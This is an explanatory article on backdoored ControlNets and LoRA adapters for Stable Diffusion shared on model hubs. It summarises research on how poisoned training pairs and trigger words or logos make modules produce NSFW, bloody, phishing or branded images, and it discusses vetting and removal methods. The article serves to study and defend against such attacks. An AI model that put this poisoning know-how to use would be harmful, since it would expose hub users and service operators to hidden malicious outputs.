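# Poisoned add-on modules for generative models: how ControlNets, LoRA adapters and embeddings shared on model hubs can carry backdoors, and how to vet them

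## What add-on modules are and how a poisoned one behaves

Stable Diffusion is an image generator whose developers released its weights, the numbers set in training that determine what it draws, so anyone can download it and run it at home. Few users retrain it. Most attach a smaller file that changes it in one respect, such as making it paint in watercolour or copy the pose in a photograph. The large model, whose own weights stay the same, is called the *backbone*, and the smaller file is an *add-on module*. Language models can use such modules too. People share them on *model hubs*, public sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai where anyone can upload and download files.

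The stranger who trains a module can make it do its advertised job on nearly every input, but something quite different on the few inputs that contain a mark they chose. How a small module can change a whole picture depends on where it enters the backbone's computation.

### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). The design begins with an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder turns a latent back into an image. *ControlNet-XS* (Zavadski, Feiden and Rother, 2023) uses a latent of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each, so a 512 by 512 image in three colours shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. Nearly all the computation happens on this smaller grid.

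Between encoder and decoder sits the denoising network. During training, the program takes the latent of a real picture, mixes in a known amount of random noise, and scores the network on how well it estimates that noise. The score is the squared error

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise that went in, z_t the noisy latent, t the noise level, c the caption in encoded form, and ε_θ the network's estimate. Training adjusts the weights θ to bring this error down on average over many pictures, captions and noise levels.

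To generate an image, the program starts from a latent of pure random noise. It gives the network this latent, the current noise level and the user's prompt, which a separate text encoder has turned into vectors. The network estimates the noise, and the program removes part of it and feeds the slightly cleaner latent back in for the next step. Zavadski and colleagues give 50 steps as an example. After the last step, the decoder runs once to turn the latent into a picture. The prompt influences the picture through cross-attention layers, which compute how much each word should count at each position.

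Every denoising step uses the same network, so anything that alters the network's noise estimate does so at every step. Repeated shifts in the same direction can lead the process to a different image.

The network itself is a U-Net. In Stable Diffusion it has 25 blocks: twelve encoder blocks that work at ever coarser resolution, one middle block, and twelve decoder blocks that go back up. Skip connections carry the output of each encoder block straight across to the decoder. (This encoder is part of the denoising network and has nothing to do with the autoencoder's.)

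### ControlNets, LoRA adapters and embeddings

Words are a poor means of fixing a layout. A *ControlNet* lets the user supply a guiding image as well, the *conditioning map*, which may be an edge drawing, a depth map or a stick figure in a certain pose. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, lock the backbone and make a second copy of its twelve encoder blocks and its middle block, weights included. Training changes only the copy. At each denoising step the copy receives the same noisy latent as the backbone, plus the conditioning map, which a tiny extra network has reduced to the 64 by 64 grid. The copy's outputs go back into the backbone by plain addition, at the twelve skip connections and the middle block. For a single block, Zhang and colleagues write this as

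y_c = F(x; Θ) + Z₂( F( x + Z₁(c); Θ_c ) )

Here F is the block, x the features that enter it, Θ the locked weights, Θ_c the weights of the copy and c the encoded conditioning map. The first term is what the backbone would compute without the module, and the second is what the module adds.

Z₁ and Z₂ are connecting layers whose weights all start at zero, which Zhang and colleagues call zero convolutions. At the first training step, the second term is therefore zero and the combined network behaves exactly like the backbone alone. *Text2Thermal* (2026), which uses the same design to generate thermal images, explains that this keeps random noise from disturbing the pretrained features and lets the new branch gain influence gradually. Zhang and colleagues found that the pictures look good throughout training, but that the model starts to follow the map suddenly, usually within 10,000 steps.

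The zero start protects the backbone only at the beginning of training. In the finished module, nothing in the formula caps the second term or confines it to layout. Zavadski and colleagues point out that the copied encoder has a representation that can generate images by itself. Zhang and colleagues also blank out half of the prompts during training so that the ControlNet gets better at recognising the content of a scene directly from the map. A clean ControlNet therefore already influences what appears in the picture as well as where, and a poisoned one can use that influence to override the prompt.

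A *LoRA adapter* works on the weights. The name stands for low-rank adaptation, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for language models and that image-model users have since taken up. Most of a neural network consists of weight matrices, each of which multiplies the input of a layer. Ordinary retraining would produce a new matrix of the same size as the old one, W. Hu and colleagues leave W alone and learn the change to it as a product of two thin matrices, B and A. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the number r, the rank, is small. When a user loads the adapter, the layer computes with

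W + αBA

The factor α is the strength setting. According to Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, users typically set it between 0, which switches the adapter off, and 1, and Civitai lists a recommended value for each adapter. (Hu and colleagues also use the letter α, for a constant that scales the update during training. It is a different quantity from the user's slider.)

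*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula for an adapter's size: an adapter of rank r needs r × (inputs + outputs) numbers for each weight matrix it modifies. A 1,280 by 1,280 matrix has 1,638,400 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it needs 16 × 2,560 = 40,960 numbers, or 2.5% as many.

This 2.5% measures storage and is a poor guide to the size of the effect. The product BA is a full 1,280 by 1,280 matrix, so the adapter can shift every weight in W, although the shifts must follow a pattern made up of at most sixteen independent components. Sixteen components are often enough. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288, and they cut the stored file for a task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A user can also add BA to W and save the sum, in which case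 the adapter's effect remains in the combined weights but the adapter is no longer a separate file.

The third kind of module, a *textual inversion embedding*, is a learned vector for one word in the prompt rather than a change to the features or the weight matrices. A text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each in a table. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, replace the vector for a placeholder word with one learned from three to five pictures of an object or a style, while the text encoder and the denoising network stay fixed. The user can then write the new word into any sentence ("an oil painting of …"), and the backbone treats it like any other word. An embedding has a narrower reach than the other two modules because it enters the computation only when its word is in the prompt.

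ControlNets are larger than the usual description of add-on modules as small files suggests. Chen and colleagues put Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 0.86 billion parameters. The model card for Qualcomm's mobile port, *ControlNet-Canny*, lists 361 million parameters for the ControlNet and 865 million for the U-Net, which makes the module 42% as large as the network it steers. The card does not name the version of Stable Diffusion, but its figures are consistent with other listings for version 1.5. Refiners' *Controlnet Tile (control_v11f1e_sd15_tile)*, made for that version, is listed at 0.4 billion parameters. lllyasviel's edge-map ControlNet for the same version, published on Hugging Face as *ControlNet-v1-1 / control_v11p_sd15_canny.pth*, takes up 1.45 GB, about what 361 million parameters need at four bytes each. At two bytes each the size halves, which matches the figure of about 723 MB in ComfyUI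 Wiki's *Stable Diffusion 1.5*. Zavadski and colleagues shrank the ControlNet by a factor of 6.5 or more and report better images.

Chen and colleagues report that LoRA files are often between 2 MB and 200 MB. An embedding is smaller, since a vector of a thousand numbers takes up about 4 KB.

### What a backdoor is and how researchers measure one

Suppose someone publishes a LoRA adapter for watercolour pictures. It paints gardens, faces and streets as well as any similar adapter, but when the prompt contains the word "harbour", a lemonade brand's logo appears on a sail or a wall. The author has given the adapter a *backdoor*, a behaviour trained into the weights that appears only when a *trigger*, here the word "harbour", is present. For an adapter or an embedding, the trigger is usually a word or phrase. For a ControlNet, it can be a visual pattern in the conditioning map. An attacker can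 choose a common word to reach ordinary users who type it by chance, or an odd string of characters to reserve the behaviour for people who know the string.

The term "trigger" can be confusing because hubs also use it for a harmless feature. Civitai lists "trigger words" for its LoRA adapters, which, as Chen and colleagues explain, are the words that call up the advertised style or character. The watercolour adapter's page might list such a word, but it would not disclose a backdoor's trigger.

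Backdoors in neural networks are older than these modules. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that a maliciously trained image classifier can achieve state-of-the-art performance on its user's own test samples and still misbehave on inputs the attacker has chosen. In 2023, Chou, Chen and Ho extended this to image generation in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, with an attack named BadDiffusion. They call their paper the first study of backdoors in diffusion models, though they acknowledge an earlier work that had tampered with only the text encoder. They assume a victim who downloads a published model and accepts it if the quality of its images matches the description, a check that the attacker has trained the backdoored model to pass.

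Two figures describe how well a backdoor works. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. If a tester writes 200 prompts containing "harbour" and 184 of the pictures show the logo, the rate is 92%. The *error trigger rate* is the share of ordinary inputs on which the backdoor fires by accident. If the logo also appears in 5 of 500 pictures whose prompts never mention a harbour, that rate is 1%. A clean adapter may occasionally produce a logo too, so Chen and colleagues subtract its rate from the poisoned adapter's. If the clean adapter produced 2 stray logos in 500 pictures, the 1% would fall to 0.6%.

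A low error trigger rate keeps the backdoor hidden. A user who tries the watercolour adapter on 50 ordinary prompts has about a 40% chance of seeing the logo at least once if the rate is 1%, and about a 5% chance if it is 0.1%.

The success rate also depends on how success is judged, so rates from different papers aren't directly comparable. Chen and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, judge each picture and had people check its rejections. Lapid and Dubin (2025), who attack ControlNets in *Losing Control*, count a picture as a success only if an automatic classifier finds it unsafe with a probability above 0.7 and it also resembles the attacker's chosen image closely enough on a separate similarity score.

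### Three ways a download can do harm

The checks that catch other dangers in a downloaded file do not catch a backdoor in the weights.

Some files run code as they load. Many weight files use pickle, the standard Python format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding what it stores, and these instructions can call functions. An attacker can insert a call to a harmful function, which the victim's computer will run before any picture appears. Hubs scan for such calls. In its listing of ControlNet files for Stable Diffusion 1.5, Hugging Face shows the three functions and classes that each pickle imports, all routinely used to rebuild arrays of numbers, and marks the files "Safe". That label covers only code, and a ControlNet with a backdoor in its weights could import the same three items. The safetensors format stores only arrays and metadata, which removes the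 danger of code running at loading, but a backdoor in the arrays would remain.

Other harm comes from text that steers the running system. Downloads for language models often include a chat template, a short script that arranges the system's instructions and the user's messages into the single string the model reads. Anyone who edits the template can add an instruction that the user never sees. The weights may be clean in such a case, and a person who opens the template can read what it does.

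A backdoor proper consists only of weight values, so it needs no suspicious function or odd sentence. A poisoned LoRA adapter holds pairs of matrices, just as a clean one does, and the same multiplications produce both the watercolour style and the logo in the harbour picture. The program that loads the adapter therefore has no separate malicious part to reject.

### The malicious publisher and the unwitting publisher

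In the simplest case, the attacker trains the module and uploads it himself. This *malicious publisher* picks the data and the training objective, tests the backdoor before release and writes the description on the hub. Chou and colleagues assume such an attacker, and so do Chen and colleagues, who note that he does not control or know which backbone a user will attach the adapter to, or which other adapters the user will combine it with.

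An *unwitting publisher* is an honest author who trains a module on data that somebody else has poisoned. Lapid and Dubin describe this case for ControlNets, with an attacker who supplies a small part of the training set but takes no part in the training and has no access to the model's architecture. The honest author then runs the standard training procedure, which puts the backdoor into the module. Lapid and Dubin's experiments give the attacker an advantage that this scenario does not, because they stop training once the backdoor works on all 50 validation samples, and an honest author would not know to run that check. They also note that anyone can upload a malicious ControlNet directly, and their experiments fit that route at least as well.

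Someone deciding whether to trust a download needs different evidence to rule out a malicious publisher than to rule out an honest one who unknowingly trained on poisoned data. A long record of good uploads is some reason to think that a publisher is not malicious. It is much weaker evidence that the training data is clean, particularly if the publisher collected it from the open web, because he can sincerely vouch for a module without knowing it has a backdoor. Knowing where the data came from helps more in this second case, and it also lets the publisher examine the data and retrain the module if a problem comes to light.

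## A poisoned ControlNet

In *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025), Lapid and Dubin of the AI security company DeepKeep further trained existing ControlNets for Stable Diffusion on photographs, a few of which they had tampered with. They did not change the usual training procedure. The resulting modules still turned edge drawings into faces and objects, but when a particular logo appeared in the corner of the drawing, they produced a "not safe for work" (NSFW) picture that the researchers had chosen in advance.

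### Ordinary training on altered examples

A ControlNet is trained on images, each paired with a conditioning map. A fixed program normally computes the map from the image, for example by tracing its edges.

Lapid and Dubin keep the usual training score, the squared error of the noise estimate. In their poisoned pairs, the map comes from an ordinary photograph to which they have added the trigger, while the image is the NSFW target, the same one in every poisoned pair. The formula for adding noise shows why this is enough:

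z_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x is the image in latent form, ε the noise, z_t the noisy result, and ᾱ_t a known number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the noise level t rises. A network that had x could rearrange the formula and calculate ε exactly. An edge map normally gives only outlines, so the network has to guess colours and textures, and some error remains. In the poisoned pairs, the logo determines the entire image because it always appears with the same target. A ControlNet that detects the logo and has memorised the target can therefore bring its error on these pairs close to zero. Standard training pushes the ControlNet to do this, so someone reading the training script would find nothing wrong.

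At the lowest poisoning rate, about ten in a thousand training pairs are poisoned. But each poisoned pair recurs in every pass through the data, and Lapid and Dubin allow up to a hundred passes.

They write the noise estimate of the combined system as a sum. With the prompt left out for brevity, it is

ε_total(z_t, t, c) = ε_θ(z_t, t) + ε_φ(z_t, t, c)

where θ stands for the weights of the backbone, φ for those of the ControlNet, and c for the conditioning map. This is shorthand, since a ControlNet adds its outputs to the backbone's internal features and not to the final estimate. One can read the second term as the difference that the module makes to the estimate. With an ordinary map, this difference pulls the picture towards the layout in the map. With the logo in the map, it pulls towards the target, and it does so again at every denoising step.

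Training changes φ but not θ, so a checksum of the backbone file (a short code that changes when any byte of the file changes) will be the same before and after a user installs the poisoned module. Downloading a fresh copy of the backbone from its developers won't help either. A checksum of the ControlNet file is of limited use because it can only confirm that the user has the file the publisher uploaded.

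An earlier attack on ControlNets lacked this advantage. In *Control ControlNet*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) combined triggers in the conditioning image with triggers in the prompt, and also altered the text encoder. A victim would have to install the altered encoder along with the ControlNet, and comparing it with the official encoder file would show the change. Pan and colleagues posted their first version in July 2024, a year before Lapid and Dubin posted theirs, which does not cite them.

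### How often the trigger works

Lapid and Dubin took their images from two standard collections, CelebA-HQ (30,000 photographs of celebrities' faces) and ImageNet (about 1.2 million photographs of objects in 1,000 categories). From each they used 1,000 images for training, 50 for validation and 100 for the final test. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2 as backbones. The trigger was DeepKeep's logo, which always appeared in the same corner and covered 10% of the image.

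The revised version of *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* adds experiments with Stable Diffusion XL, a larger backbone, and with a ControlNet that takes body poses instead of edges, tested on the MPII dataset. The new results, in the last three rows of the table below, come from a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes. That summary reproduces the older results without error.

| Images | Conditioning map | Backbone | Success at 1% poison | At 5% | At 10% |
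|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | edges | SD 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet | edges | SD 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA-HQ | edges | SD 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| CelebA-HQ | edges | SD 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |
| ImageNet | edges | SD XL | 8% | 61% | 78% |
| CelebA-HQ | edges | SD XL | 11% | 100% | 84% |
| MPII | poses | SD 1.5 | 80% | 99% | 74% |

Each figure comes from only 100 test images, so the 64% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and the difference between 90% and 91% is not meaningful. But the margin is far too small to explain the larger irregularities, such as the success rate for faces on Stable Diffusion 2, which falls from 98% to 74% when the share of poisoned data rises from 1% to 5%, and then climbs back to 92%.

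The summary on Paper Notes attributes the falls at 10% poison to overfitting. That may be right for some rows, but it doesn't easily explain a fall at 5% and a recovery at 10%. Lapid and Dubin suggest that the trigger is "intrinsically less potent" for faces on Stable Diffusion 2, based on further tests of the modules with 5% poison. But the same combination reached 98% with 1% poison, so I doubt the weakness is intrinsic.

 

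A likelier cause is variation between training runs. The table gives a single figure for each setting, so nobody can tell how much a second run with the same data would differ. The two modules with 64% and 74% success did learn the target less well, so their low figures are not typing errors. Lapid and Dubin also measured how closely the triggered pictures resembled the target, on a scale where 1 means identical. Those two modules averaged 0.63 and 0.61, while the other ten in the first version averaged 0.76 or more.

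The abstract of *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* gives a success rate of 90–98% at a poisoning rate of 1%, but only three of the seven settings in the table fall in that range. The other four are 8%, 11%, 64% and 80%. The attack is much more reliable at a poisoning rate of 5%, where five of the seven settings reach 96% or above.

The low figures for Stable Diffusion XL at 1% poison are still unexplained. The larger backbone may resist the attack, or its ControlNet may need more poisoned examples or longer training to learn the backdoor. The attack still reached 100% for faces at 5% poison, so the newer backbone cannot be relied on as a protection. The pose result shows that the attack evidently does not depend on edge maps, which pick up a logo's sharp outlines. Depth maps remain untested.

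The prompts in these experiments were short templates of the form "A … person" or "A … object". The trigger overrode them, but this is weak evidence that it would override a long, detailed prompt.

### Why the strength setting matters to a tester

Users can turn a ControlNet up or down with a setting called the conditioning scale, which multiplies everything the module adds to the backbone. The module has no effect at 0 and its full effect at 1. Lapid and Dubin tested the modules with 5% poison at scales from 0.1 to 1.0 with the trigger present, and recorded the average NSFW score an automatic classifier gave the pictures.

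The score was close to zero below 0.4 for all four combinations of images and backbone. It rose steeply above 0.5, and for three of the four it had levelled off near its maximum by 0.7. The exception was again faces on Stable Diffusion 2, where the score rose more slowly and stopped at about 0.65.

A tester who runs a suspect module at a strength of 0.3 may put the right trigger in the control map and still see a harmless picture. Tests should use full strength, or the highest strength the finished system will allow.

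Running every downloaded ControlNet at a scale of 0.3 as a precaution would weaken the useful steering along with the harmful part, and Lapid and Dubin do not report how well the modules follow an ordinary map at each setting. Their threshold also comes from four modules that one team trained in the same way, and another module could have a lower threshold. Even when the NSFW score is low, the trigger may still have changed the picture in some other way.

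Changing the number of denoising steps between 20 and 100 made little difference, except for some variation in the weak module for faces. A tester can therefore use 20 steps and use the time saved to try more test maps. It also helps to look at the maps themselves, since a mark that is faint in a photograph can be clear after a program traces the edges.

These tests don't find a trigger that the tester doesn't know. A poisoned ControlNet run at full strength on ten thousand ordinary maps will produce only ordinary pictures if none of the maps contains the logo.

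### Does the module behave normally without the trigger?

Lapid and Dubin conclude that the pictures a poisoned ControlNet makes from clean inputs are indistinguishable from those of an unpoisoned model. To show this, one would train a second ControlNet on the same images without the poison, give both the same maps, prompts and starting noise, and compare the results.

Their quality table does not contain such a comparison. Its "Clean" column must refer to clean inputs fed to the poisoned module, not to an unpoisoned model. The table's rows cover only 1%, 5% and 10% poison, and the "Clean" values change from row to row, whereas an unpoisoned model would have given one value. For ImageNet on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the peak signal-to-noise ratio in that column, a measure of how closely two images match pixel by pixel, falls from 11.08 to 10.47 to 10.13 as the poison increases.

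The poison may also do some damage to clean outputs. In the same columns, the similarity between clean outputs and their reference images is 0.02 to 0.08 lower at 10% poison than at 1% in all four combinations. These are small differences between single training runs and may be due to chance. Without a row for 0% poison, we can't tell how much the first 1% reduced quality.

They report no error trigger rate either, so we don't know how often the modules produce an NSFW picture when the logo is absent. The test set would have been small for measuring this. Even if none of 100 clean inputs had set off the backdoor, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

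The gap probably matters less to someone who downloads a module than to the paper's argument. Users have no unpoisoned version to compare with and will accept a ControlNet whose pictures look good and follow the map. A slight loss of quality would not warn them, because clean modules vary in quality too. The stronger claim, that no measurement on clean inputs could distinguish a poisoned module from a clean one, remains unproven, and a hub that holds many comparable modules might want to try such measurements.

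### Who needs a low poison rate

Being able to plant a backdoor with only ten bad examples in a thousand helps an attacker who has to get his examples into somebody else's data. A malicious publisher controls the whole training set and can poison as much of it as he likes, so a low rate helps him only if more poison would spoil the clean pictures, which the quality table doesn't settle. He can also train several modules, try the trigger on each and upload the best, so disappointing results like the 64% and 74% would have wasted only some computing time.

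Lapid and Dubin rely on this route when they assume that people download finished ControlNets, of which Hugging Face hosted more than 1,100 at the time. Their formal description of the attacker, however, fits the case of the unwitting publisher.

That case is harder for the attacker than it looks from the percentages. An honest author usually collects images and computes the maps from them. If an attacker slips the NSFW target into the collection, the author's program will trace the target's own edges, producing a correctly matched pair without the trigger. The poison survives only if the author accepts ready-made pairs of images and maps, for instance from a shared dataset.

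Even then, the poisoned pairs are easy to spot. The same NSFW picture appears ten times, each time paired with the outline of an unrelated face. A duplicate search or an NSFW filter would find it. The most general check is to recompute every map from its image and compare it with the map supplied, which exposes a mismatched pair whatever the picture shows. This takes little compute, and an author who trains on other people's pairs can do it before training starts.

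It is also unclear how the 1% figure would apply to a larger dataset. All the experiments used 1,000 training images, so they can't show whether the backdoor depends on the share of poisoned pairs or on their number. In a dataset of a million images, an attacker might need to plant 10,000 pairs if the share matters, which would be hard to do unnoticed, but perhaps only ten (0.001%) if the number matters.

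Both kinds of attacker must also get the logo into the conditioning image once the module is in use. Lapid and Dubin's attacker has no access to the system that runs the ControlNet, and someone who uses the module at home on their own photographs may never give it a picture with DeepKeep's logo in the corner. The attack is more plausible against a service that accepts images from strangers, such as a website that turns children's sketches into illustrations, because the attacker can upload a marked image and embarrass the operator with the result. It is also plausible against a company that collects photographs from the web in bulk, because the attacker can leave marked pictures where the company will pick them up.

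### Removing the backdoor by further training

If further training can put a backdoor into a ControlNet, more training might take it out. The revision tests this idea, which goes by the name of *clean fine-tuning*. The owner of a suspect module freezes the backbone and trains the ControlNet on trusted images, at a tenth of the learning rate that the attack used. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.)

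According to the summary of *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion*, this cleaning reduced the attack success rate from 96% to 25% on faces, but only from 100% to 93% on ImageNet. Even a 25% rate is a risk for a service where an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeded independently with that probability, five attempts would give a 76% chance of at least one success.

According to the summary, fine-tuning on faces overwrites the backdoor because faces resemble one another, so the training steps all push the weights in a similar direction, whereas the varied pictures in ImageNet push them in many directions. This is plausible, but it rests on two datasets. A more basic reason to expect mixed results is that trusted images do not contain the trigger, so the response to the trigger never adds to the training error. Clean fine-tuning can therefore weaken that response only as a side effect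 of other changes to the weights.

A higher learning rate would produce larger side effects, and an experiment on another kind of network shows the damage these can do. *When the World Lies* (2026) studies world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to an action, so that a controller can be trained inside the prediction. The experiment applied clean fine-tuning to a poisoned world model and to one that had never contained a backdoor, then trained a fresh controller in each and measured the controller's total reward.

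At the lowest learning rate, with the full set of clean data, the controller from the poisoned model earned a reward of 952 without the trigger and 17 with it, so the backdoor was almost intact. At thirty times that rate, the gap disappeared, with rewards of 648 without the trigger and 670 with it. But the same treatment cut the reward for the model that had never been poisoned from 957 to 156. With less clean data, the high rate reduced both models' rewards to around 50.

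The numbers from the world-model experiment do not carry over to ControlNets, which may respond differently, but the owner faces the same problem. He can see how much the treatment lowers image quality by comparing ordinary pictures from before and after, but he can't tell whether the backdoor is gone because he does not know the trigger. He will therefore tend to choose a gentle setting that keeps the pictures good, and in the world-model experiment that setting left the backdoor in place. An owner with enough trusted images may do better to train a ControlNet of known origin instead.

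### Poisoned pictures as training data

Companies and researchers also use image generators to make training data for other models. A ControlNet is useful here because it can keep the layout of a real photograph while the backbone varies the rest, turning one street scene into twenty. The revision's full title emphasizes this use with the phrase "threats to responsible synthetic data pipelines". A poisoned module could insert harmful pictures into a dataset that nobody checks by hand.

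The ControlNet experiments did not train a second model on the generated pictures. Evidence that a backdoor can spread to such a model comes from attacks on the diffusion model itself. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) manipulated a diffusion model so that the pictures it generated contained hidden triggers. Models trained on these pictures acquired the backdoor, and it worked about as well as one planted directly in the training data. Lu and colleagues found this with several types of trigger, and they also tested the case where real data is scarce, which is when people most need synthetic pictures. *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*, a paper for the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, describes how one infected generator can pass a backdoor to many downstream models.

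These attacks differ from the poisoned ControlNet in where the trigger sits. In the ControlNet attack, the trigger is in the input, and the output is a picture that does not belong in the dataset. The attack by Lu and colleagues puts the trigger in the output, where a model trained on that output can learn to react to it. To pass on a backdoor this way, a ControlNet would have to add marks to pictures made from ordinary maps. Its design does not rule this out, since it adds to the backbone's features at every step, but Lapid and Dubin did not try it.

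As built, the ControlNet attack would contaminate a dataset only in proportion to the number of source photographs that carry the trigger logo. If 20 of 10,000 photographs carry it and the trigger works 96% of the time, the attack would corrupt about 19 generated images. An NSFW filter on the output would catch most of them, but it would miss a small mark in an otherwise normal image. A team that trains a classifier on generated images therefore can't rely on a content filter to keep backdoors out of it.

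## Poisoned LoRA files on image-model sharing sites

Home users may well type the common word that triggers a poisoned LoRA adapter, though few will ever give a poisoned ControlNet the marked picture that triggers it. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of LoRA attack, which they called PoisonLoRA, by making poisoned versions of popular adapters from Civitai and uploading some of them to Civitai and to Liblib, a similar Chinese site.

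### A common word or a secret phrase

The first kind of attack, concept hijacking, ties a general word to something the attacker wants people to see. In one experiment, the word "sportswear" in a prompt made the model add a Nike logo to the image. In another, an everyday adjective made it add a line of text with the address of a fictitious phishing site. The victim is an ordinary user who gets the style he downloaded the adapter for, but with an advertisement or phishing lure added to the image.

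DreamShaper, the popular backbone on which Chen and colleagues built their adapters, drew a Nike logo in 13.8% of sportswear pictures with no adapter and in 4.4% to 11% with clean adapters. A user therefore can't infer a backdoor from a single logo. Ten pictures would usually be enough to distinguish a rate above 90% from one near 10%, but only a user who already suspected the trigger word would make the comparison. A web address looks much odder in a painting, but it is less useful to the attacker than a link in an email because the victim can't click on it and would have to type it in.

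The second kind is task injection. A password-like phrase makes the adapter produce sexual or bloody images, and without the phrase it does only what is described on its page. The attacker, or someone who bought the phrase from him, triggers the backdoor. People who run an image model at home have little need for a secret phrase, because no filter restricts their use of the base model. The attack makes more sense on a hosted generator that blocks certain words in prompts, where it can be used to produce banned images or embarrass the operator.

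### Three aims that get in each other's way

The attacker wants the backdoor to work nearly every time, the adapter to behave normally otherwise, and the backdoor to survive whatever users do to the file. The last aim is the hardest to combine with the other two. A layer with an adapter uses the weights W + αBA, and the attacker controls only B and A. The user chooses the backbone that supplies W, sets the adapter's strength α, and may add other adapters.

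A backdoor that depends on the exact weights of one backbone may fail on another. The attacker can make it stronger so that it withstands such changes, but a stronger backdoor tends to leak into prompts that don't contain the trigger. Chen and colleagues prepare their adapters in advance for changes in the backbone and the strength. The trade-off is still visible in their results. This is what happened to the phishing lure in an adapter for manga line art when they varied the strength:

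| Strength | Attack success rate | Error trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 96% | 16% |
| 1.3 | 92% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 66% |

The lure works well and stays hidden only at strengths close to full. It almost never appears at 0.8, a setting many users might choose, while at 1.5 it appears in two thirds of the pictures whose prompts contain only the adapter's advertised word. The Nike logo depends less on the strength setting. It appears in 56% to 80% of triggered pictures at a strength of 0.7, and its error trigger rate never goes above 10%.

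A low setting is not dependable protection, because an attacker can strengthen the adapter before uploading it. Running ordinary prompts with the adapter's strength set well above 1 would be a simple test, which the table suggests but Chen and colleagues don't propose. It would soon expose a lure like this one, but it would rarely have exposed the bloody images, whose error trigger rate stayed at 6% or below at every strength.

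### How often the backdoors worked

Chen and colleagues poisoned seven popular adapters, including ones for oil painting, 3D rendering and portraits with doll-like features. They tested each of the four hidden behaviours on five of the seven adapters, for a total of twenty combinations. They ran the main tests on DreamShaper at full strength. For each setting, they generated ten pictures for each of 50 captions from a standard collection, 500 in all.

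| Hidden behaviour | Attack success rate, range | Average | Error trigger rate, neutral prompts | Error trigger rate, prompts with the advertised word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing address | 86.4–97.8% | 93.4% | 0% | 2% |
| Nike logo | 91.2–96.4% | 92.7% | 0–4% | 0–6% |
| Sexual images | 84.8–99.2% | 88.9% | 0–4% | 0–6% |
| Bloody images | 90–100% | 97.0% | 0% | 0% |

The success rates are high but depend on the wording of the prompt. The prompts for the logo and the address contained both the trigger and the word advertised on the adapter's page, as an ordinary user's prompt would. Without the advertised word, the phishing address in one fantasy-landscape adapter appeared in 10.8% of the pictures instead of 97.8%. The secret phrases could show the opposite pattern. In the line-art adapter, the phrase for bloody images worked 98% of the time alone but 28.4% of the time with the advertised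 word. Anyone who tests a suspicious word should therefore try it both with and without the advertised word.

The zeros in the last two columns are less exact than they look. Every error trigger rate in the main table is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that each was measured on 50 pictures rather than 500. If the backdoor fired in none of 50 pictures, the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

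The rates were also higher on the live sites, where Chen and colleagues generated 100 pictures per setting and tried five samplers, or procedures for removing the noise step by step. The phishing address never appeared by accident, but the Nike logo did in 8% to 24% of pictures on Civitai and 12% to 27% on Liblib, depending on the sampler. Repeated measurements of what seems to be the same Civitai setting gave 7%, 9% and 10%, so differences of a few points mean little. But 24% is far above the "near-zero" rate that Chen and colleagues claim for the attack. At that rate, a user who made ten ordinary pictures would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one stray logo, though they might think nothing of it.

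The experiments also compare each poisoned adapter with the clean adapter it came from, which the ControlNet work does not do. On an automatic scale of visual difference where 0 means identical, pictures from the two adapters differed by 0.23 to 0.52 on neutral prompts. Two batches from the same clean adapter with different random starting noise differed by 0.47. By this measure, the poison changed ordinary pictures about as much as changing the starting noise did.

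Seven existing attacks did far worse under the same conditions. None succeeded in more than 7.4% of pictures, and for the logo they did no better than clean adapters. However, Chen and colleagues gave these attacks only 50 training pictures, ten of them poisoned, and several of the methods were designed for large datasets and whole models. Ordinary LoRA training can still carry a backdoor. In *TokenScanner*, Liu and Zhang (2026) trained 120 adapters with one of the seven, VillanDiffusion, on much more data and found that the backdoors worked well. PoisonLoRA's advantage is that it needs little data. For the secret phrase it needs no pictures at all, and poisoning an adapter this way took 17 seconds, compared with about five minutes to train a clean one.

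Liu and Zhang also rebuilt PoisonLoRA, with 120 adapters of each kind, and checked that these worked, so evidence for the attack comes from more than one laboratory.

### Other backbones and mixed adapters

On Civitai, Chen and colleagues moved two poisoned adapters from DreamShaper to three other backbones, and the success rate stayed between 94% and 100%. On Liblib, with DreamShaper and four further backbones, it was between 83% and 100%. The eight backbones are closely related, however, since all seven adapters were made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and an adapter fits only a backbone whose matrices have the right shape. The tests show that a backdoor keeps working when users switch between community versions of that model, as users of these adapters do, but not that the same file would work on a newer design.

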